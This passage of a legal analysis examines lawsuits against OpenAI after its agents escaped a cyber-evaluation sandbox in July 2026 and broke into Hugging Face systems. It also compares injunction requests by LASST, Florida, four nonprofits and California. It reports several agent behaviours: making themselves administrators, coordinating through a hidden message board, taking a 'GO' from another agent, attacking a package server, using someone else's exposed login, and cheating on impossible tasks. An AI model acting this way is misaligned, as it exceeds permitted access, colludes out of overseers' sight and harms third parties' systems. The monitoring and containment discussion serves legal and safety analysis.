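The restart on 7 July shows what a careful company would need to check. By then, OpenAI had blocked the route by which agents made themselves administrators, removed the shared login and restricted requests to the server. Its timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, but does not identify who or what made them. Anyone who saw those attempts at the time had reason to ask whether agents were still trying to get out.

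Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages, but it also left in place what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings. It would have been safer to restart with a different model, or at least to monitor the same one much more closely.

OpenAI's position would be strongest if it had found the cause of the first escape, looked for similar flaws, removed anything the agents left behind and confirmed that its monitors were working. It would be weakest if staff restarted the test to meet a deadline without knowing how the agents had escaped.

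OpenAI's own report would make a repeat of July's events harder to defend. The company now tells others that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that models may find flaws nobody knew about, so it could hardly defend itself to a judge in 2027 by saying it had trusted a single repair. It is also drawing up clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules are good safety practice, but they would also help LASST, which could ask what the person who approved the restart knew. In July, knowledge of the warnings was spread among different people.

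#### Whether "knowingly" rewards weak monitoring

These two cases suggest that companies have an awkward incentive not to monitor their agents. Good monitors create a record of every alert, and if staff respond badly to one, that record may prove that they knew about the problem.

The incentive to monitor less is weaker than it looks, because a company that gets an alert can stop the agent, and if it does so in time there is no violation. Monitoring adds legal risk only for a company that ignores the alerts. The doctrine of willful blindness also limits how far OpenAI could cut back. OpenAI has announced that monitoring is mandatory and would have caught the July agents, so quietly dropping it would look like an attempt to avoid bad news.

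Less obvious choices would be harder to police. OpenAI could raise the threshold for paging staff, keep records for a shorter time or show outside assessors less. Each choice could have an innocent explanation, such as too many false alarms, but would make it harder to prove what OpenAI knew.

A judge could remove the incentive by forbidding access that OpenAI knew or *should have known* about. But CDAFA punishes only knowing access, so a broader order based on the hacking claim would be open to challenge. LASST's separate claim of unfair business practices is a better basis for such wording, because the weak monitoring could itself be the unfair practice. The judge could also order OpenAI to monitor its tests, but a California rule about appeals could delay that order's effect.

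#### A penetration test the target has agreed to

In a penetration test, a company asks someone to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. If an OpenAI agent does this with the company's agreement, the access is authorized, so the ban on knowingly accessing computers without permission would not apply.

A company's permission may not cover every computer an agent reaches, because companies rarely own all the systems they use. In July, agents that had entered Hugging Face's servers then collected credentials for its code repositories, messaging platform and cloud services. If Hugging Face had agreed to a test of its servers, that agreement might not have covered its suppliers' systems.

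Even human testers can be wrong about who is entitled to give permission. In 2019 Iowa's court system hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and computers. Two Coalfire employees broke into a county courthouse at night, and the sheriff arrested them because he thought the state had no right to authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

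OpenAI would be at more risk if its agent went beyond the agreed systems during a penetration test than if an agent escaped from a sealed test, because staff normally follow penetration tests closely. If they watched the agent enter a supplier's server and let it continue, they would know about the access and probably also that the client had not authorized it. A written list of permitted systems, with network controls that block everything else, would prevent most such problems. The agent would also have to understand that only the client can extend the list, so the agent that accepted a "GO" from another agent in July would have been unsuitable.

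#### A customer's agent visits a site that bans bots

Suppose a customer gives an OpenAI agent the password to their account at an online store and asks it to buy something. The store's terms forbid automated tools. The customer has agreed to the access but the store has not.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal case about almost the same situation, suggests that the answer depends on whose computer contacts the store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do on the page.

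Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant's traffic. Amazon tried technical blocks and cease-and-desist letters, then sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and CDAFA.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. On that view, a customer's permission is not enough when the site objects. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order told Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's protected systems and not to open accounts there, or use or take control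 of existing ones, to let the agents in. Perplexity also had to destroy the data it had obtained and certify that it had complied.

The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the appeals court put the order on hold on 16 March, a day before it would have taken effect. On 4 August the court overturned it.

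The Ninth Circuit's reasoning, as described in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with them. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one accessing it, because the federal law refers to access by a person and the assistant is a tool, however advanced. The court reached the same result under CDAFA, recognizing that the statute defines access more broadly but finding that the question is still which person accesses the computer or causes the access.

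The court decided the appeal on that point, so it did not have to settle whether a customer's password can authorize an agent the site has banned. It also said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws.

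The decision ended the preliminary injunction but not the lawsuit. Amazon told Engadget that it was evaluating its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

If a San Francisco judge followed the Ninth Circuit, OpenAI would not violate the access ban when a customer's agent works through a browser on the customer's own computer, because the customer would be the one accessing the store. A federal court's reading of a California statute does not bind the state's courts, but it would carry weight.

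Ropes & Gray advises AI developers that the result may be different when an agent runs on the developer's computers and those computers contact the store. OpenAI has offered both kinds of agent. In 2025 it released the Atlas browser, which runs on the user's machine, and ChatGPT agent, which used a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted.

Even then, a line in the store's terms would probably not be enough to put OpenAI in violation. In *Power Ventures*, where Facebook had sent a warning letter, the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal hacking law. OpenAI also doesn't know what millions of websites say about bots. It would know much more if a store wrote to it or if its agent got around a technical block. To reduce the risk of violating the ban, OpenAI could identify its agents to websites, respect blocks and keep a list of sites that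 have told it to stay out. The Ninth Circuit's decision still allows stores to sue for breach of contract.

The requested order might reach further than the decision, because it covers agents that OpenAI merely "develops". A judge who accepted the Ninth Circuit's view would have good reason to exclude agents that customers control.

The decision could still help LASST with the July breach. No customer was directing those agents, and if an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user. But the same reasoning makes it harder to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, since a tool doesn't know anything. The Ninth Circuit also said that ambiguities in the federal hacking law should be resolved against liability because it is a criminal statute. OpenAI can make the same argument about "knowingly" in CDAFA.

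### Prohibitory and mandatory orders

Under California law, a *prohibitory* injunction forbids conduct and normally stays in force while the defendant appeals. A *mandatory* injunction requires the defendant to do something that changes the existing situation, and an appeal automatically suspends it.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). A trial judge had found that a county board broke the state's open-meetings law when it filled a vacant seat, and ordered the board to rescind the appointment and let the governor choose someone. The Supreme Court held that the order was mandatory, so the board's appointee could keep the seat during the appeal.

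The difference could matter a lot to LASST, because an appeal can take more than a year. As written, the access ban is prohibitory, so if LASST won, OpenAI would have to obey it immediately unless a court suspended it.

OpenAI could argue that judges consider an order's effects as well as its wording, and that it can't obey this one without rebuilding its test systems, but a case against Uber and Lyft suggests that this argument would fail. In 2020 a San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction under the UCL and state employment law, barring the companies from misclassifying their drivers as independent contractors. The judge issued the order even though complying would have required them to reorganize their businesses. An appeals court suspended it at their request, on certain conditions, but upheld it later that year in *People v. Uber Technologies*. OpenAI could comply more easily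 than Uber, because it could choose not to run any test it can't contain.

If the judge added specific safeguards to the order, such as an instruction to install monitors or hire an outside auditor, that part would probably be mandatory, so OpenAI could suspend it just by appealing. Judges are also more reluctant to grant mandatory orders before trial. LASST might therefore have to wait longer for safeguards if it asked the court to specify them in detail.

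Careful wording could avoid some of this. "OpenAI must monitor every cyber evaluation" requires action, while "OpenAI must not run a cyber evaluation without monitoring it" forbids a particular kind of test. A court might treat the two the same, but the second is more likely to stay in force during an appeal. OpenAI doesn't currently have to run any particular test, so it could obey the second version by not running cyber evaluations.

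Perplexity had to ask for a stay because an appeal in federal court does not automatically suspend either kind of injunction. Under California's rule, its appeal would probably have suspended the parts of Chesney's order about destroying data and certifying compliance, but not the ban on using Amazon accounts.

### Effects on safety testing

The most serious objection to the order is that it could discourage tests of what a dangerous model can do. If OpenAI's lawyers saw every cyber evaluation as a possible contempt case, staff might run fewer evaluations, or easier ones that make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI might then release a model without knowing how well it could hack.

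Some ways of making the tests safer would also make them less informative. OpenAI gave some of the July agents far more time to reason than customers' agents get, to find the limits of their ability. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Cutting their reasoning time would reduce the risk of an escape, but could also hide abilities that a patient attacker might bring out.

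Two other precautions would not make it harder to measure how well a model can hack. One is to close any indirect route to the public internet, which an agent does not need to attack a program inside its own sandbox. The other is to let agents report that a task is impossible, which would remove one of their main reasons for cheating.

Stronger containment is still expensive. OpenAI says its response to the breach has caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A smaller developer might find such burdens much harder to bear. But OpenAI accepted them before LASST sued, so they come mainly from testing these models responsibly, and only part could be attributed to any future order.

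OpenAI could also point to the Ninth Circuit's comments on the Amazon injunction. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges thought the injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and restrict the development of new AI technology. The comparison is weak because the Amazon order would have stopped Perplexity from offering a shopping service that its users wanted, whereas the access ban would stop OpenAI from knowingly hacking people.

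Running fewer evaluations would not mean fewer escapes either, since the trouble began in training. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open some linked files and tried to attack the package server to get them. On 13 May another agent, looking for a missing protein file, used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login. If OpenAI canceled every cyber evaluation, its agents could still break into systems, and OpenAI would know less about how capable they are of doing so. The access ban would apply to both training and testing, so canceling the tests would be a poor way to comply.

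The threat to openness seems more serious. Much of LASST's complaint came from the August reports, and under a permanent order every published account of an escape could become evidence of contempt. OpenAI might therefore publish less after the next incident or give outside investigators narrower questions. A judge could reduce this risk by considering prompt disclosure when deciding whether a violation was willful, but OpenAI could not count on that.

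Whitmer thinks the pressure on developers is good. He told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push AI companies to change how they build their models, so that agents don't break out like this again. He argues that companies will build safer agents if they are legally responsible for what the agents do.

The access ban would create some of that pressure, but less than Whitmer hopes. It would not bind OpenAI's competitors, although a ruling that OpenAI broke the law would worry their lawyers. OpenAI had announced most of its repairs a month before LASST sued, so they would not be a result of the order. The order would matter most later, when a competitor is ahead, a release is late and someone at OpenAI proposes restarting a test before the staff know how the last agent escaped.

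## The case after filing and the larger suits that followed

A search of press coverage on 6 December 2026 found no ruling or hearing in LASST's case, no answer or motion from OpenAI, no amended complaint, no move to federal court, and no case number or judge's name. Reporters often ignore routine filings, so the San Francisco court's register may list some of these.

Others have asked for much broader orders. Florida applied for one the day before LASST sued. In November four nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from building more capable systems, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. California's suit matters most to LASST because it covers the same events and the state doesn't have to prove it lost anything.

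### What normally happens next in LASST's case

Ten weeks without news is normal. A plaintiff in California has 60 days to serve a complaint (formally deliver it to the defendant), so LASST had until the end of November. OpenAI then has 30 days to respond, and the two sides can agree to add 15 more. OpenAI's response was due around the end of October if LASST served the complaint at once, but may not be due until mid-January if LASST waited until the deadline.

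OpenAI could respond with a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. OpenAI would argue that even if the facts in the complaint are true, they don't support a valid claim. The judge would have to assume those facts are true but would not have to accept LASST's conclusions, so LASST could not defeat a demurrer just by alleging that OpenAI was willfully blind. It would need to point to facts that could support that conclusion, such as the alerts in June and the restart on 7 July. If the judge found them insufficient, LASST would probably get a chance to rewrite the complaint, so an early win for OpenAI might not end the case.

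OpenAI could also file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation. In California, a plaintiff can request documents ten days after serving the complaint, even if the defendant hasn't responded, and a demurrer doesn't automatically stop this. LASST most needs OpenAI's internal messages from June and July, so a dispute over requests for them could matter more than the first ruling on the law.

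Moving the case to federal court looks difficult. LASST relies only on state law. Federal courts also hear some disputes between citizens of different states, and Constantin describes LASST as a New York nonprofit. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a company sued in its home state generally can't move a case on that basis. Even if OpenAI succeeded, it would gain little. LASST would probably fail the federal standing test, but a federal court that lacks jurisdiction over a case moved from state court must send it back, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016).

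The San Francisco court can act quickly on request. In April, a week after the woman suing as Jane Doe filed her case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost nothing new. LASST would have a harder time getting an emergency order, but if it hasn't applied for one, that is part of the reason its case is moving slowly.

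### Florida's request to restrict model development

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued first, filing a complaint in Highlands County on 1 June against several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. The case then went to federal court, but in September a federal judge in Fort Pierce returned it to the state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which is Florida's term for a preliminary one. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) notes that he described the situation in dire terms.

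Uthmeier's request would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he argues outside control is needed because OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

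It is unclear how much the first part would restrict. Bot Mutiny describes it as a demand for independent oversight, which could mean letting outsiders watch the work and report on it. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, refers to independent guardrails, which suggests limits that someone other than OpenAI designs or enforces. If no outside body were ready to provide them, the order would effectively ban new models until such a body was ready.

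OpenAI might point to the four outside groups now assessing its models, but none of them can stop it from training one.

The part about minors fits Florida's case well, since Law360 describes the suit as accusing OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. The part about development is harder to connect to the case. Florida filed its original complaint more than a month before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have been among the original grounds. Because a temporary injunction is supposed to prevent harm from the conduct the case is about, Florida would have to show that new models are likely to harm young people in the same way, or add the July events to its claims.

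A Florida judge can readily restrict what OpenAI offers to children in Florida, but restricting what a California company builds in California is a much bigger step. OpenAI could argue that Florida's consumer protection law doesn't reach that far. Florida could reply that models built in California are on sale in Florida within weeks, though that supports restricting their sale rather than their development.

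A search on 6 December found no report of a decision. If Florida wins, the ruling wouldn't bind a judge in San Francisco, but it would affect LASST's case in practice because OpenAI could say another court was already supervising its development work.

Eight other states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints and noted that the states share counsel. Iowa's attorney general had led the August letter telling OpenAI to preserve its evidence about Hugging Face. But many of the October claims resemble those the states had brought against Meta over teenagers and social media, and have little to do with agents that break into computers.

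### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers include Whitmer and Harrow, who also represent LASST, and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Like LASST, the groups are suing under the UCL and must establish standing.

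The plaintiffs want to halt further development of the companies' AI, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They cite the July breach and the similar incidents that followed, and argue that the companies neither understand their systems nor can reliably control them. They conclude that more capable systems would do more harm and that the companies "must be stopped".

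Much of their evidence consists of the defendants' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite a filing Anthropic made two days before the suit as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

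These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but their value as evidence varies a lot. Companies list remote disasters in share offerings partly because investors can sue over risks that were left out. Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence comes from a February 2015 blog post, written months before OpenAI existed. Amodei's estimate is better evidence because it is recent and specific. But an estimated one-in-four chance of disaster from AI in general doesn't show which of Anthropic's practices is unlawful or unfair, and it isn't evidence against Meta.

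The July breach came from failures of containment, so it supports an order about containment much better than an order to stop building models. To justify that second order, the plaintiffs have to show that no amount of containment would be enough, and experts disagree about that. A California judge may also abstain from deciding a policy question of this kind.

The nonprofits' suit could weaken LASST's case. The access ban that LASST wants makes sense only if OpenAI can keep its agents out of other people's computers. In the November complaint, the same two lawyers allege that "there is no reliable method to control" the companies' AI systems. OpenAI could quote that in LASST's case and argue that the access ban amounts to a freeze, because the only sure way to obey it would be to stop. LASST could fairly reply that the ban covers only knowing access, and that a company can close a sandbox's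 route to the internet without solving the wider problem of controlling AI. LASST also isn't a plaintiff in the November case. Still, a judge inclined to see the access ban as modest may reconsider after reading what the same lawyers asked for six weeks later.

The companies had 30 days after service to reply formally, so even if the plaintiffs served all of them on the day they sued, no reply was due until mid-December.

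### California's suit over the breach

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the two defendants in LASST's case, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, also in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He calls talk of "rogue" AI a distraction from the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

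Bonta makes two accusations that LASST is not known to have made. He says OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls over its tests while failing to follow its own policies, and that it obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

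The most important new allegation in Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure depends on what counts as losing control, and might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that took over a company's servers. Even so, OpenAI will find it much harder to describe the July escape as an isolated accident, which helps anyone trying to show that another escape is likely. The figure is less useful for proving what OpenAI knew in July, unless staff had noticed some of the 80 incidents before then.

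#### Public nuisance

Besides the UCL, California relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. In *Acuna*, the California Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to uphold San Jose's order against gang members. A state can ask the court for "abatement", which means removing the hazard, not just paying for the damage.

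A nuisance claim could spare California from having to prove that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face, which is a problem for LASST's hacking claim. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The government had to prove that they knew about the hazard, but not that they knew which houses contained the paint. By the same reasoning, California might need to show only that OpenAI knew its testing endangered other people's computers. The alerts of May and June are much better evidence of that than of knowledge that agents were inside Hugging Face.

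OpenAI has some good objections. A public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the July attack was mainly on one company. The attack also ended on 13 July, and OpenAI has since rebuilt its test environment, so there may be nothing left to abate. California answers that the hazard is OpenAI's testing, which continues and threatens any computer connected to the internet. Courts have long treated explosives stored near houses as a nuisance even before they explode. Whether a badly contained AI agent is similar enough to stored explosives is a new question, and the answer may depend on how well OpenAI has repaired its test environment.

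#### The penalties

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). That is the maximum under the UCL. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline counted, the maximum would be about $44 million.

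The accusation that OpenAI misled the public could cost the company far more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that large because the trial judge had counted a very large number of separate misleading communications. OpenAI has published its safety promises to an enormous audience. A judge could treat every reader as a separate violation, though they wouldn't have to, and that possibility gives the state much more leverage than LASST has.

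OpenAI had until at least 16 December to respond in court, though its August report already gives its side of the missed warnings.

### How the four requests compare

| | LASST | Florida | Four nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date in 2026** | 29 September | 28 September, in a suit filed on 1 June | 12 November | 16 November |
| **Defendants** | OpenAI | OpenAI and Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI companies | OpenAI |
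| **Legal basis** | UCL, mainly through CDAFA | State consumer protection law | UCL | UCL and public nuisance |
| **Conduct to be stopped** | Knowing access to computers without authorization, including through AI agents | Developing models without independent guardrails; offering ChatGPT to minors | Further development of the companies' AI | Developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
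| **Money sought** | Attorneys' fees, no damages | None through the injunction request | No damages or penalties, which private UCL plaintiffs can't get | $2,500 per violation |
| **Must the plaintiff prove its own loss?** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Status** | No ruling found on 6 December | No ruling found on 6 December | Replies not due before mid-December | Reply not due before 16 December |

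LASST seeks the narrowest order. Its access ban would forbid only conduct that is already a crime, while the orders sought in the other suits would restrict lawful work to prevent harm. LASST's order should therefore be the easiest to defend on its merits, but unlike either state, LASST must first establish standing.

### What California's suit could mean for LASST's

California cannot take over LASST's case. Some laws that let private parties sue on the public's behalf, such as the state's False Claims Act, also let the government step in and run the suit, but the UCL does not. LASST and the state can both pursue OpenAI over the same breach, and no one can settle LASST's claim without its consent.

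#### Putting the cases before one judge

The court could still join the cases for practical purposes through coordination, California's procedure for similar cases in different counties. The procedure has already been used for suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that on 3 February Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits and recommended hearing them in San Francisco. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists several suits from Los Angeles, which shows why coordination was needed. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the order as a sign that suits over AI harms had become large-scale product litigation.

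LASST, the four nonprofits and California all sued in San Francisco, so their cases don't need coordination, the procedure for joining cases filed in different counties. The court can declare the cases "related" and give them to one judge if they arise from the same events or would otherwise make two judges do the same work. Lawyers who know of a related case have to notify the court, normally within 15 days. If the cases already have their own judges, the judge with the oldest case, here LASST's, usually decides whether they are related. Otherwise the presiding judge can decide.

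LASST's case and California's are obvious candidates to be handled together, because they share the same defendants, the same breach and much of the same evidence. The nonprofits' suit overlaps much less, since it involves four other companies and mostly concerns future dangers. Although LASST's own lawyers brought that suit, LASST would have good reason to keep its case separate, because deciding whether five companies may go on building AI will take far longer than resolving a dispute over one break-in.

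Having one judge wouldn't merge the claims, but that judge could consolidate the two breach cases for trial or pause LASST's while the state's went ahead. The judge might favor a pause if California can win the same protection without any argument over staff time. Joining cases can also slow them down, as it did in the coordinated ChatGPT suits, where Murphy paused all 12 until a trial judge was in place.

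#### Evidence and findings

California's suit could help LASST most by producing evidence. The state already has some of OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas, and it has more money and staff than LASST to fight for the rest. LASST could ask OpenAI for copies of whatever it gives the state. If those documents showed that someone had decided not to look for a second message board in July, they would help both plaintiffs.

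A finding in the state's case might also help LASST. California courts can stop a defendant from contesting an issue it has already litigated and lost, even against a new opponent. If the state proved that OpenAI knew about the break-in, LASST might not have to prove it again. But the finding would have to be final, which in California means after any appeals, and concern the same question. A finding that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous might be enough to win the nuisance claim without establishing knowing access under CDAFA.

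If OpenAI defeated the state, it would find it harder to use that victory against LASST, because LASST wouldn't have been a party. In *People v. Pacific Land Research* (1977), the California Supreme Court described this kind of state suit as law enforcement to protect the public, not a case brought for private parties. OpenAI might answer that LASST also seeks to protect the public, so the state already represented its interests. That argument is stronger against LASST than against a victim who wants money back.

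#### If California gets an order first

The state could get an order before LASST does by applying for a preliminary injunction, which is easier for public officials to obtain. A judge would then ask what LASST's access ban would add. If the state's order covered only testing, the ban would also cover agents that OpenAI's customers use, and LASST could enforce it without waiting for the Attorney General. But a judge might not think these advantages justify a second order.

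A settlement could make LASST's request look even less necessary, because OpenAI might agree to detailed safeguards that a judge would hesitate to impose, such as outside audits or a rule about restarting tests. Bonta has negotiated with the company before. In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments about safety oversight in an agreement under which he didn't oppose its restructuring.

The timing could also affect whether LASST gets its attorneys' fees. California courts can award fees to a private plaintiff who enforces an important public right, but they consider whether private enforcement was necessary. OpenAI would say that it wasn't, because the Attorney General had also sued. LASST would point out that it sued seven weeks before he did. LASST might recover fees without winning a judgment if it could show that its suit caused OpenAI to change its conduct and that it had tried to settle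 before suing. The August repairs wouldn't count, because they came before the suit.

Companies that settle with a state usually don't admit breaking the law. A settlement without an admission would give LASST no finding to rely on and would leave the meaning of "knowingly" undecided for the next company whose agents access computers without authorization. LASST might then want to continue its case to get a ruling, while OpenAI would argue that the state's settlement had removed any need for an injunction.
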